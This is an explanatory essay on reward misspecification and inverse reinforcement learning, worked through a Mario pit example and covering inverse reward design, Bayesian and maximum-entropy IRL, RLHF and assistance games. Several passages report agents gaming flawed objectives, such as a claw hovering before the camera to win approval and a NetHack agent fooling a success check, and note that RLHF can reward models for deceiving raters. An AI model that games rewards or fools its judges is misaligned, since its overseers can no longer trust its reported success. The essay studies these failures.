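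Two of their games resemble the case of Mario's pit. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that has to return to the surface. Unlike in Mario, the objective took death into account, through a small penalty the researchers had added for the end of a game. The penalty was too small, because an agent that stayed down gained more by shooting enemies for longer than it lost when the game ended. In Montezuma's Revenge, the human judges marked down deaths, which don't lower the game's own score, and the agent became passive.

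Comparisons also make it hard to learn how much a person values each outcome. A person who prefers a reward of 11 to one of 10 gives the same answer as a person who prefers 100 to 10. In the pit example, learning that a player would rather not lose a life doesn't show whether the life is worth 2 points or 20, and whether Mario should jump depends on that value. The program would need comparisons that weigh a life against different amounts of progress.

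*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised their developers, and several have the same causes as Murphy's failures. In one, a robot claw was trained to grasp objects using human judgements of video clips. The people watched from a single angle, so the claw could earn approval by moving between the camera and the object. The judgements left out depth, and the researchers fixed this by adding visual depth cues. In another, an agent practised the shooting game Doom inside a neural network that imitated the game. It found ways of moving that stopped the monsters' fireballs from forming, but these worked only in the imitation. The agent had reached situations unlike the network's training data, where the network's predictions were wrong.

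A third account shows that a more capable search can find flaws that weaker ones miss. In NetHack, a dungeon game, an agent had to reach a character called the Oracle several levels down. An automatic check recorded success 40% of the time, far more than expected, because it counted a trick. The agent stayed on the first level, ate a monster that causes hallucinations, and waited until a nearby monster happened to look like the Oracle. The flaw was in the check, which was written by hand, but the agent also had a learned reward that encouraged it to explore. Earlier algorithms had never found the trick, and the researchers suspected that the learned reward had led the agent to rarer parts of the game.

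*Fidelity Regret* (2026) measures the effect of search directly. Language models proposed designs and received scores from a low-fidelity simulator, with a more faithful simulator as the reference. Regret rose from 0.602 to 0.742 as the models went from one round of refinement to five, but only when they received the low-fidelity score. Claude Opus 4.5 reached the best possible low-fidelity score in 86% of runs, against 60% for the smaller Haiku 4.5, and its regret was 0.053 higher. That difference is small and barely distinguishable from zero, but the effect of extra rounds is clearer. Giving playfun more futures to consider under a flawed objective could make Mario's choices worse, although Murphy thought level 1-3 needed more of them.

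### Treating the objective as evidence

All these programs act as if the objective were correct in every situation. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposed that a machine should instead treat its objective as evidence of what the designer wanted, and rely on it mainly in the kinds of situation the designer had in mind.

In their example, an engineer called Alice writes a reward for a robot that has to reach a target, keeping to dirt paths and off the grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice didn't consider and her reward doesn't mention. If the robot takes the reward literally, it drives across the lava when that is the shortest way.

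The alternative is to ask which true rewards would have led Alice to write what she wrote. Let *φ* be a list of counts for a trajectory, such as the number of steps on grass or on lava, and let *w* be the list of weights that says how much each count matters. The reward is the weighted sum *w·φ*. Let *w̃* be the weights Alice wrote, and *φ̃* the average counts when a robot follows them on her training map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour on that map, so the probability of writing *w̃* when the true weights are *w* is proportional to exp(*β w·φ̃*). A higher *β* means a more reliable designer. Bayes' rule then gives

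P(*w* | *w̃*) ∝ P(*w*) × exp(*β w·φ̃*) / *Z*(*w*),

where P(*w*) is the robot's belief before it received the reward, and *Z*(*w*) adds up the same exponential for every reward Alice could have written.

The training map has no lava, so the lava count is zero whatever Alice writes. The weight on lava is therefore multiplied by zero in the exponential and in every term of *Z*(*w*), so it doesn't affect the result. The robot learns about dirt and grass, but its initial belief that lava could be terrible or harmless doesn't change.

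The same reasoning applies to an objective learned from a recording in which nobody dies. Suppose a life could be worth either 0 or 5 points. Both values explain the play about equally well, since a player who cares only about progress also avoids pits. The jump at the gap is worth either 5.2 or 5.2 − 0.4 × 5 = 3.2. If each is equally likely, the average is 4.2, which is more than the 4 points from the safe route, so a program that maximises expected value still jumps. Uncertainty alone doesn't prevent the jump, because taking the average is the same as being sure that a life is worth 2.5 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot plan for the worst plausible reward. For the jump, that is 3.2, less than the safe route's 4, so Mario doesn't jump.

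*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a similar example in which the reward is learned from demonstrations. An agent can reach its goal sooner by crossing one tile whose reward the demonstrations leave uncertain. By the average estimate, crossing is worth 8.0 and turning away is worth 5.2, so the agent crosses. When the researchers subtract two standard deviations to allow for uncertainty, the value of crossing falls to 2.7 and the agent goes round the tile.

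Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their method on small maps of dirt and grass, and added lava to 5% of the squares only after fixing the reward. Robots that treated the reward as evidence entered the lava less often than robots that took it literally, even when they had no label for lava and had to work from 50 raw sensor readings. Both kinds of robot did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that first sorted each square into dirt, grass or target. The classifier could mistake lava for the target, which misled the literal robots. The inference became harder for the other robots because the reward was no longer a simple weighted sum of the sensor readings. They had to find a weighted sum that matched the behaviour and also work out how uncertain to be about it.

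### What caution costs

A robot that avoids whatever its designer didn't foresee also avoids good surprises, such as the giant pot of gold in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' example. In the pit example, if the player doesn't care about lives at all, caution loses 1.2 points at every gap.

An early version of Murphy's search judged each move by the worst of several random futures. With this version, Mario jumped cleanly over Goombas but hesitated at medium-sized pits. Murphy later decided that taking the minimum is "always silly (at least if we believe our objective function)", because the program chooses which future to follow and need not pick the worst. This is a good argument against judging moves by their worst random future, but it doesn't apply to inverse reward design, which takes the worst case over possible objectives because the one it was given may be wrong.

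Worst-case planning also depends on the zero point of each candidate objective. Suppose one candidate gives 10 to jumping and 9 to waiting, and another gives 2 to jumping and 3 to waiting. The worst cases are 2 for jumping and 3 for waiting, so Mario waits. Adding 10 to both of the second candidate's scores doesn't change which action scores higher under it, but the worst cases become 10 and 9, so Mario jumps. The robot therefore needs a common reference point to compare candidates. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues got the best results using average behaviour on the training map as the reference point, but expected the best choice to vary from case to case.

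The method also has to solve a planning problem during inference, which is slow in complex environments. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used only weighted sums of features, and the method can't be expected to work unless the candidates include something close to the true reward. Adding caution to learnfun would not have helped in *The Karate Kid*, because every candidate would still have counted only rising bytes.

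Penalising a program for straying from its training data can also backfire. When Tien and colleagues tried this, performance got even worse because the penalty gave the robot something else to exploit.

Another option is to ask the person. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) corrects the reward using a person's comparisons of trajectories from a reference policy with trajectories from the policy that does best under the current reward. For Mario, this would mean showing Murphy the fall next to ordinary play and asking which he preferred. The fall does no harm in an emulator, because the program can reload the game, but a robot in the real world would need to ask before it reached the lava.

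## How do inverse reinforcement learning algorithms infer a reward function?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from behaviour, much as inverse reward design infers the intended reward from a written one. Learnfun used only the values that went up in the console's memory while Murphy played. An IRL algorithm also uses what the player could have done instead, because we learn more from a choice when we know which alternatives the person passed over.

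Most IRL algorithms run one loop inside another. The inner loop takes a candidate reward function and computes how someone with that reward would behave. The outer loop compares this with the person's recorded behaviour and adjusts the candidate. The main methods differ in how they measure the fit, and researchers developed most of them to fix a weakness in an earlier method.

### Requiring the player to be right

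Ng and Russell assume that the observed policy is optimal and look for reward functions under which it is. In the corridor game, suppose the far door is worth *a* points, the near door is worth *b*, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by 0.9. Walking right is optimal if 0.81*a* ≥ *b*. The recording therefore rules out values such as *a* = 6 and *b* = 5, but not *a* = 6 and *b* = 4.

A larger game has one such inequality for every state and every action the player didn't take. Let *V* list the return the player can expect from each state. Let *P*π hold the probabilities of moving between states when the player acts as observed, and *P*ₐ the probabilities when the player takes action *a* instead. Songhwai Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a set of lecture slides, derives the condition for a reward that depends only on the state. The immediate reward is then the same whatever the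 player does, so only the future matters, and the observed policy is optimal if *P*π*V* ≥ *P*ₐ*V* for every action. Since *V* = *R* + *γP*π*V*, we can replace *V* with (*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R*, where *R* lists the rewards and *γ* is the discount factor. This gives

(*P*π − *P*ₐ)(*I* − *γP*π)⁻¹*R* ≥ 0,

a set of linear inequalities that a computer can solve quickly. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell use such conditions to describe every reward function that fits a policy, then give three algorithms for picking one.

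A reward of zero everywhere satisfies all the inequalities, because every policy is then optimal. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto list two more difficulties. The program usually has only a few recorded trajectories, not the whole policy, and the method fails if the expert isn't optimal. In the pit example, a player who jumps at one gap and takes the safe route at an identical one can be optimal only if a life is worth exactly 3 points.

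Among the candidate rewards, Ng and Russell prefer those that make the observed policy beat the alternatives by a wide margin. If each door in the corridor can be worth 0 to 10 points, the margin is widest when the doors are worth 10 and 0, even if the player values them at 6 and 4. Rawat and Rust report an objection by Brian Ziebart and colleagues that margin methods assume the demonstrated behaviour is clearly better than the alternatives. Real demonstrations are noisy, and the program's description of the task always misses something the expert cared about.

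### Matching the expert's totals

In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) pursued the easier goal of getting a program to perform a task such as driving as well as the expert did, even if it never found the expert's reward function.

They assume that the reward is a weighted sum *w·φ* of known features, such as progress made and lives lost. The expected return of a policy is then *w·μ*, where *μ* lists the expected total of each feature, with later amounts discounted. Let *μ*ₑ be the expert's totals. If the program's totals are within a distance *ε* of these, and the weights have length at most 1, then

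|*w·μ* − *w·μ*ₑ| ≤ ‖*w*‖ × ‖*μ* − *μ*ₑ‖ ≤ *ε*.

The program therefore does almost as well as the expert whatever the true weights are. To find such a policy, the algorithm repeats three steps:

1. It finds weights under which the expert beats every policy found so far by the widest margin.
2. It uses ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, and adds this policy to the list.
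3. It stops when the margin is smaller than *ε*, and mixes the listed policies so that their average totals match the expert's.

Abbeel and Ng proved that this ends after a small number of rounds.

At the gap, a player who always takes the safe route averages 4 points of progress and no lives lost. One who always jumps averages 5.2 points and 0.4 lives lost. A program that matches the cautious player's averages avoids the jump without learning how much progress a life is worth. But on a level where Mario has no safe route, it can't rely on those averages, because it has to weigh lives against progress.

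Different behaviours can also produce the same totals. A driver who stays in the middle of three lanes has the same average lane position as one who spends half the time in each outer lane. Oh describes the problem as "too many solutions".

### Weighing reward functions by their probability

Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir proposed Bayesian IRL in 2007. Their method doesn't settle on a single reward function. It gives each candidate a probability and updates these probabilities as the person acts. It assumes noisily rational choice, so better actions are more likely but mistakes are possible. The probability of a reward function *r* after a recording *D* is

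P(*r* | *D*) ∝ P(*r*) × ∏ₜ exp(*β Q*ᵣ(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)) / Σₐ exp(*β Q*ᵣ(*s*ₜ, *a*)).

Here *Q*ᵣ(*s*, *a*) is the expected return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting optimally afterwards. The product has one factor for each choice in the recording, and *β* measures how reliable the player is, as it did for Alice.

Suppose a life is worth either 0 or 20 points, the program thinks both equally likely, and *β* is 0.5. The safe route is worth 4 either way, while the jump is worth 5.2 if lives don't matter and −2.8 if a life is worth 20. The player takes the safe route with probability

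- exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(2.6)) = 0.354 if a life is worth 0, and
- exp(2) / (exp(2) + exp(−1.4)) = 0.968 if a life is worth 20.

After one safe choice, the probability that a life is worth 20 is 0.968 / (0.968 + 0.354) = 0.73. Further choices at the same kind of gap change it as follows.

| Player's choices so far | Belief that a life is worth 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.50 |
| Safe | 0.73 |
| Safe, safe | 0.88 |
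| Safe, safe, safe | 0.95 |
| Safe, safe, safe, jump | 0.50 |

A single jump cancels the evidence from three safe choices, because a player who doesn't care about lives often takes the safe route by chance, while one who values a life at 20 points jumps only 3% of the time.

The result depends heavily on *β*. With *β* = 0, the player chooses at random and the program learns nothing. With *β* = 5, one safe choice raises the belief from 0.50 to 0.998. As *β* grows without limit, each choice becomes a strict constraint of the kind Ng and Russell used, and a safe choice followed by a jump would rule out both candidates. Someone has to set or estimate *β*, and too high a value makes the program too confident after only a few choices.

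Ramachandran and Amir also showed that Ng and Russell's margin method gives the most probable reward function under a particular prior, which favours rewards that are zero in most states. Anyone using the method is therefore implicitly assuming that people's rewards tend to be zero in most states.

Bayesian IRL is slow because it randomly samples candidate reward functions and has to solve the planning problem again for each one. It is also biased because it scores one action at a time. For example, a driver might have three equally good routes to a destination. Turning left at the first junction leads to one of them, and turning right leads to a second junction where the other two divide. Both turns lead to equally good routes, so the model gives each turn a probability of 1/2. The three equally good routes therefore get unequal probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4.

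### Spreading probability over whole trajectories

In 2008 Ziebart and colleagues removed this bias by giving probabilities to whole trajectories. In maximum-entropy IRL, a trajectory *τ* with feature totals *φ*(*τ*) has probability

P(*τ*) = exp(*w·φ*(*τ*)) / *Z*,

where *Z* adds up the same exponential for every possible trajectory. Three equally good routes now get 1/3 each.

The formula also offers a way to choose among the many behaviours that match the expert's totals. Of all the probability distributions whose average totals match the recording, it gives the one with the highest entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. This distribution assumes the least beyond what the data show. If average lane position is the only feature, though, the predicted driver uses all three lanes equally instead of keeping to the middle one, so somebody has to add a feature for staying in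 lane.

During training, the program computes the feature totals its current weights predict, subtracts them from the expert's totals, and moves the weights in the direction of the difference. If recorded drivers cover 70% of their distance on motorways and the model predicts 50%, the program increases the weight on motorways.

*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) applied the method to over 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. The model could predict a driver's next turn, the route to a known destination, or the destination from the first part of a trip. According to Rawat and Rust, it correctly predicted nearly 80% of the paths held back for testing.

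This method suits streets because a car that turns left reliably ends up on the left-hand street. When chance affects the outcome, the original formula treats lucky results almost as if the player had chosen them. For the player who values a life at 20 points, the formula gives the jump a weight of 0.6 × exp(0.5 × 10) + 0.4 × exp(0.5 × −22), or about 89, and the safe route a weight of exp(0.5 × 4), or 7.4. It therefore predicts that the player jumps 92% of the time, whereas using expected values would give 3%. The prediction is also 92% if a life is worth nothing, so the program would learn almost nothing about the value of a life from watching the player take the safe route.

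Ziebart and colleagues corrected this in 2010 with maximum *causal* entropy, which counts the randomness in the person's choices but not the randomness of the world. For a single gap, it gives the same probabilities as the Bayesian example. Economists had already derived nearly the same formula by assuming that the person chooses optimally but responds to things an observer can't see, which makes the choice look random. A safe choice at the gap might then be due to a sore thumb rather than an error.

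### Neural networks and an adversary

As first published, all these methods relied on people to choose the features. A weighted sum of progress and lives lost can't make the last life more valuable than the others unless someone adds a feature for it. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaced the weighted sum with a neural network, which can learn such a relationship without an added feature.

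*Z* is infeasible to compute in any large task because it is a sum over every possible trajectory. Guided cost learning (2016) estimates it from a sample of trajectories, which it reweights to correct for how it drew them. It also runs the inner loop for only a few steps each time the reward changes, instead of solving the whole planning problem again.

In 2016, Jonathan Ho and Stefano Ermon avoided the sum with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which trains two networks. One, the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's actions from the program's. The other is the program's policy, which learns to produce actions that the discriminator mistakes for the expert's. When training succeeds, the discriminator is no more accurate than chance, so the program has a good policy but no reward function.

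Adversarial IRL (AIRL), which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced in 2018, gives the discriminator a form from which a reward can be read off. Its estimate of the probability that an action came from the expert is

*D*(*s*, *a*) = exp(*f*(*s*, *a*)) / (exp(*f*(*s*, *a*)) + *π*(*a* | *s*)),

where *π*(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the current policy takes the action, and *f* is the part the network learns. When the discriminator can only guess, *D* is 1/2 and *f* equals log *π*(*a* | *s*). For the player who values a life at 20 points, that would be log 0.968 = −0.03 for the safe route and log 0.032 = −3.43 for the jump. The difference is 3.4, which is exactly *β* times the 6.8 points between the two options, so the player's reward has left its mark on *f*.

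In longer games, *f* also reflects how the training environment works, because an action's value depends on where it leads. Fu and colleagues therefore split *f* into *g*(*s*) + *γh*(*s*′) − *h*(*s*), where *s*′ is the next state. The *h* terms account for how promising each state is in the training environment, and *g* is the reward that a program can use in other environments. This method let the simulated ant learn to crawl on two legs. Their proof that *g* recovers the true reward, up to a constant, applies only when an action taken in a given state always leads to the same next state and the reward depends only on the state.

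Few real choices meet those conditions. Rawat and Rust describe a 2026 study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments and decide after each episode whether to continue. The cost of continuing depends on the action, so the proof doesn't cover this case. Lee and colleagues handled this by setting the value of quitting to zero and measuring everything else relative to it. They then used the learned rewards to simulate other ways of charging. In the simulations, publishers earned more by putting paywalls at the most gripping episodes and leaving the weaker ones free.

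Silue, Amaya-Corredor and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid-AIRL*, tried adversarial IRL on two-player limit Texas hold'em, a form of poker in which players hide their cards and usually learn the result only at the end of a hand. The method struggled to infer a reward informative enough to learn from. They added a penalty for departing from the expert's actions, and another for differences between the learned reward and the true reward wherever the recordings include it. Learning became faster and steadier. The second penalty is possible in poker because the true reward is the money won, but nobody has such a record of what a person values. Without it, the method falls back largely on imitation. Silue and colleagues also warn that adversarial training alone doesn't guarantee that the learned reward agrees with the true one.

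### Choosing where the expert plays

Better algorithms can't make up for uninformative recordings. Suppose the program is estimating whether a player values a life at 10 points or 20. With the usual gap, where the safe route gains 4 points, one safe choice raises the probability of 20 only from 0.50 to 0.55, because players with either value usually avoid the jump. If the designers change the level so that the safe route loses a point, a player who values a life at 10 will usually jump and one who values it at 20 usually won't. A safe choice there raises the probability of 20 to 0.74.

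*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that chooses which environment the expert demonstrates in next. The environments come from a fixed set that share a reward but differ in how actions lead to outcomes. The algorithm first goes through them in turn to get a rough estimate of the reward. Then it picks whichever environment would reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain and that affect behaviour somewhere in the set. After the first phase, the loss from acting on the learned reward shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of demonstrations, at a rate that doesn't depend on the number of environments.

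In one test, the program chose among 100 small mazes with three goals of different value. When it chose actively from the start, 20 demonstrations reduced the worst-case loss as much as 100 demonstrations did when it went through the mazes in turn. It often picked mazes in which every goal was walled off. The expert wandered at random in these mazes, which showed that the remaining squares were all worth the same.

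The rewards also carried over to 1,000 environments outside the training set. After 100 demonstrations in a varied set of environments, the worst-case loss was 0.13 with actively chosen environments, 0.20 with environments taken in turn, 0.20 for a program that copied the expert and 0.96 for GAIL. However, no number of demonstrations can reveal any part of a reward that makes no difference to behaviour in any of the available environments.

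The expert in these tests was a program that followed the assumed choice rule exactly, with a known *β*, in worlds small enough to list every state. Villin and colleagues extend their guarantee to experts who depart from the rule, but it then allows an extra error proportional to how far the expert is from optimal. The tests don't show whether a person would give useful demonstrations in a maze without a solution.

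### Comparisons, corrections and the off switch

People reveal what they want in other ways than by performing a task. They push a robot's arm aside, say "not there", or switch the machine off. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that a program can read many of these signals with one formula. It needs to know which options the person was choosing from, and what robot behaviour each option stands for. They call the link between an option and a behaviour the *grounding*, and write it *ψ*. The probability that the person picks option *c* from the set *C* is then

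P(*c* | *r*) = exp(*β r*(*ψ*(*c*))) / Σ exp(*β r*(*ψ*(*c*′))),

where the sum runs over every option *c*′ in *C*. A demonstration fits this pattern if we treat it as a choice from all the trajectories the person could have performed.

| Signal | Options | Behaviour that each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Two trajectories | The trajectory itself |
| Demonstration | Every possible trajectory | The trajectory itself |
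| Push on a robot's arm | Every possible push | The robot's path, bent smoothly to pass through the new point |
| Off switch | Switch off, or do nothing | Stopping there for good, or carrying on as planned |
| Praise or scolding | Praise, or scold | What the robot did, or what the person had expected |

The formula also lets the program learn from being switched off. Suppose Mario is about to jump and the player switches the program off, which leaves him standing at the edge for 0 points. With *β* = 0.5, the player does this with probability 0.07 if lives are worthless and 0.80 if a life is worth 20. One press raises the program's belief that a life is worth 20 from 0.50 to 0.92. This is a larger increase than two safe choices produce, because the player gave up all the available progress to prevent the jump. A program that treated the switch only as a command to stop would try the same jump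 next time.

The state of a room can also be evidence of what people value. If a carpet on the shortest path across the room is spotless, people have presumably been walking around it. The reward Alice wrote for her robot is evidence too, because she chose it from all the rewards she could have written. When the program has several kinds of evidence, it multiplies their probabilities, as it did with the three safe choices.

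The weak point is the set of options the person had, which the program usually has to guess. If the player never noticed the safe route, they were choosing only between jumping the gap and standing still, so the jump is much weaker evidence of how much they value a life. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with a wrong model of the person may infer a worse reward than a designer would have written by hand.

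They also tested which kind of signal a program should ask for. In their small environments, demonstrations were the most informative at first, when the program knew little, and comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. Ibarz and colleagues had also used demonstrations first and then comparisons for their Atari agents.

### Why language models learn from comparisons

With only two options, the formula becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The probability that a person prefers *A* to *B* is

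P(*A* over *B*) = exp(*β r*(*A*)) / (exp(*β r*(*A*)) + exp(*β r*(*B*))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(*r*(*A*) − *r*(*B*)))).

The choice probability depends only on the difference between the two rewards. The earlier choice between jumping and the safe route was modelled the same way, so 0.354 and 0.968 are Bradley–Terry probabilities.

Researchers train a neural network on comparisons by adjusting it to make the answers people gave as probable as possible. If the network scores two items at 1.0 and 0.4, with *β* = 1, it predicts that people will prefer the higher-scoring item 65% of the time. When a person picks the lower-scoring item, training raises that item's score and lowers the other's. The adjustment is larger when the network gave the person's choice a lower probability.

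Comparisons have become the usual source of rewards for language models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a model first learns to imitate replies that people have written. People then compare pairs of the model's replies, a reward model learns from their choices, and the language model is trained to produce replies that the reward model scores highly. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) described this pipeline and its variants as the dominant way to train general assistants. RLHF uses demonstrations before comparisons, the order that worked best for Jeon and colleagues.

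A demonstration is useful only if the person can do the task well, but many people who couldn't write a good proof or poem can tell which of two is better. Comparisons also make the mathematics far easier. Treating a reply as a demonstration means comparing it with everything the person could have written, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 words there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible sequences of a hundred words. A comparison has only two options, so the denominator of the choice probability has two terms, and the program can compute it without solving a planning problem.

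The person, though, judges how a reply looks. Laidlaw and colleagues point out that people can be fooled into approving unhelpful replies, which rewards a model for deceiving them. Raters also usually judge one reply at a time, so training gives little reward for asking what the user meant instead of producing a reply that looks finished.

### Two players with one reward

Cooperative IRL, described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, is the simplest kind of assistance game. A person and a robot earn the same reward, but only the person knows what that reward is. The robot gains nothing by fooling the person, because its payoff is the real reward rather than the person's opinion of its work. It also has a reason to ask questions whenever the answer could improve what it does next.

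The person, in turn, has a reason to teach, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that teaching can require the person to act less efficiently. In their example, a person and a robot make paperclips and staples. The person first makes two items, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. Someone working alone would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that sees two staples infers that the person prefers staples and makes 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. Making one of each therefore loses 0.02 on the person's own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's.

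The same effect appeared in a simulated navigation task. An expert who went straight to the best spot taught the robot little beyond that spot's location. When the demonstration was designed for teaching, the expert also visited the other good areas, and the robot estimated the reward more accurately.

An assistance game is hard to solve because the robot has to plan without knowing the goal. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that the best joint strategy depends only on the current state and the robot's beliefs about the reward, so the robot needn't remember the whole history. Even so, earlier researchers had worked only with tiny games and a handful of possible goals. Hadfield-Menell said on the podcast AXRP that building current systems as assistance games would not by itself do much to reduce the risks from very advanced AI, because the available methods for tracking uncertainty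 about goals weren't good enough.

### Building a house without seeing the plan

Laidlaw and colleagues took assistance games to a much larger scale in 2025. In their version of the building game Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. Each block that either of them correctly places or removes earns a point, and each mistake loses one. The world is 11 × 10 × 10 blocks, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, compared with fewer than 20 possible goals in earlier work.

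An assistant trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, learned to build almost nothing because most blocks it placed early in training were wrong. Even with extra rewards and hints, it built only 7% of the house. AssistanceZero separates prediction from action. One part of its neural network predicts which block belongs at each position, and another predicts what the person will do next. The program then searches through possible sequences of moves, as AlphaZero does in chess, using these predictions because it can't see the person's plan. With the same simulated person, it built 27% of the house and saved the person 42 of about 200 block actions.

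How people were simulated mattered a great deal. Laidlaw and colleagues first simulated them as reward maximisers, using two reinforcement learning programs, one of which approximates noisily rational choice. Both predicted real players' actions badly and built far too fast, finishing at least 96% of the house in five minutes when real players had finished 42%. Models that imitated recorded players predicted individual actions well but built too slowly. The best compromise combined imitation with some planning and finished 44% in five minutes. Noisily rational choice, the rule behind Bayesian and maximum-entropy IRL, therefore described people poorly, at least in this task.

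With this better simulated person, they compared AssistanceZero with an assistant that had learned by imitation, as in the first stage of RLHF.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's block actions | Assistant's share of the house |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Imitation | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

Real players then built the same house alone, with each assistant, and with an expert human helper. They rated AssistanceZero's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitation assistant and 4.0 for the human. They also needed significantly fewer block actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Players were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections. For example, when it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it inferred the right height and removed the other excess blocks.

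The assistant had to infer a lot about the house but little about the player's values, because it knew from the start that a correct block earns a point and a wrong one loses a point. It had also practised on other houses of the same kind. Laidlaw and colleagues also didn't compare it with full RLHF, which is hard to apply in a game where two players act at once and most moves are just steps in some direction.

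One proposal is to treat a conversation as an assistance game. A language model would play a user with a hidden task, the assistant would try to help, and another language model that knows the task would judge the result. The assistant would then have a reason to ask clarifying questions, and would gain less by fooling the user, because the judge could check the result against the task. The assistant could still gain by fooling the judge. For programming, the proposal includes a firmer check, a set of tests that the user can't see, which would give the assistant a reason to fix bugs the user would never have noticed.

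## Why do many utility functions fit the same behaviour?

Most IRL algorithms return a single reward function, but many others usually fit the recorded behaviour equally well. In the corridor game, for instance, the farther door could be worth 6 points or 60. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward function *partially identifiable* when several candidates would fit even with unlimited data (*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*).

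The ambiguity is harmless for a given use of the learned function if any two rewards that would produce the same data also lead to the same result in that use. For example, if both values for the farther door send the program to the right, it doesn't matter which is correct.

### Changes that leave the best policy alone

Besides multiplying every reward by the same positive number, another harmless change is *potential-based shaping*. Choose any number Φ(*s*) for each state, called its potential, with Φ = 0 wherever the game ends. Then replace the reward *r* for moving from state *s* to state *s*′ with

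*r*′ = *r* + *γ*Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

In this example, a chain has three states, A, B and the end. Moving between A and B earns nothing, moving from B to the end earns 10 points, and a shortcut from A to the end earns 4. The discount factor *γ* is 0.9, and we give A a potential of 2 and B a potential of 5.

| Move | Reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 2 = 2.5 |
| B to A | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 2 − 5 = −3.2 |
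| B to the end | 10 | 10 + 0 − 5 = 5 |
| A to the end | 4 | 4 + 0 − 2 = 2 |

With the original rewards, going through B returns 0.9 × 10 = 9 and the shortcut returns 4. With the shaped rewards, going through B returns 2.5 + 0.9 × 5 = 7 and the shortcut returns 2. Both returns fall by 2, the potential of A, so going through B is still better by 5 points. Going from A to B, back to A and then through B to the end also returns 2 less, 5.29 instead of 7.29, so it is still worse than going straight through B.

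The potentials of later states cancel. Entering B adds 0.9 × 5 to the return, and leaving it one step later subtracts 5, discounted to 0.9 × 5. Only the potential of the starting state remains, so every trajectory from that state loses the same amount.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that shaping preserves the best policy for any potentials. They also proved that no other change, apart from positive rescaling, is guaranteed to preserve it unless we know more about the environment. Suppose we add a bonus of 2.5 for moving from A to B but no penalty for going back. Pacing between A and B forever then returns 2.5 / (1 − 0.81), or about 13.2, which is more than the 2.5 + 9 = 11.5 from going through B once. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to hand-written bonuses that don't come from a potential.

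The rule that Φ is 0 at the end also explains why taking 2 points off every step changed the best policy in the corridor. With a discount factor of 0.9, setting Φ to 20 in every other state takes 2 points off each step except the last, which loses 20. Taking only 2 points off the last step therefore favours short games.

### The same play, different prices for a life

Other differences between reward functions don't show up in the recording but lead to different actions in other situations. Suppose a life is worth either 20 or 60 points. At the usual gap, which Mario clears 60% of the time, the jump is worth −2.8 or −18.8, against 4 for the safe route. With *β* = 0.5, the player takes the safe route 96.8% of the time if a life is worth 20 and more than 99.99% of the time if it is worth 60. Each safe choice multiplies the odds in favour of 60 by only about 1.03, so a program that starts at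 even odds would need 90 safe choices in a row to give 60 a probability of 95%.

Now suppose Mario reaches an easier gap, which he clears 90% of the time. The jump is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 22 = 6.8 if a life is worth 20, but 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 62 = 2.8 if it is worth 60. The safe route is still worth 4, so jumping is better under the first function and worse under the second. The better choice differs between the two functions only at gaps that Mario clears between about 81% and 92% of the time. A test that used only gaps like the one in the recording would not reveal this difference.

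A single jump at the usual gap would be much better evidence than a safe choice. A player who values a life at 20 jumps there about once in 31 tries, and one who values it at 60 about once in 89,000. We can therefore learn more from noisy choices than from perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues point out for comparisons of trajectories. A perfectly consistent person's choices show only which trajectory is better, but how often a noisy person makes mistakes also depends on how much better it is. This works only if the mistakes follow the assumed rule. If a player who values a life at 60 jumps once because of a sticky button, the program will estimate that a life is worth 20.

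Watching the player at the easier gap is safer. One safe choice there multiplies the odds in favour of 60 by about 3.3, so three safe choices raise the probability the program assigns to 60 from 50% to 97%.

In these calculations, we gave the program the value of clearing the gap, 10 points. If it has to learn the values of both outcomes, it can infer only their average, −2.8, from the player's choices at the usual gap. All three of these reward functions have that average.

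| Clearing the gap | Falling in | Jump at the usual gap | Jump at the easier gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −22 | −2.8 | 6.8 |
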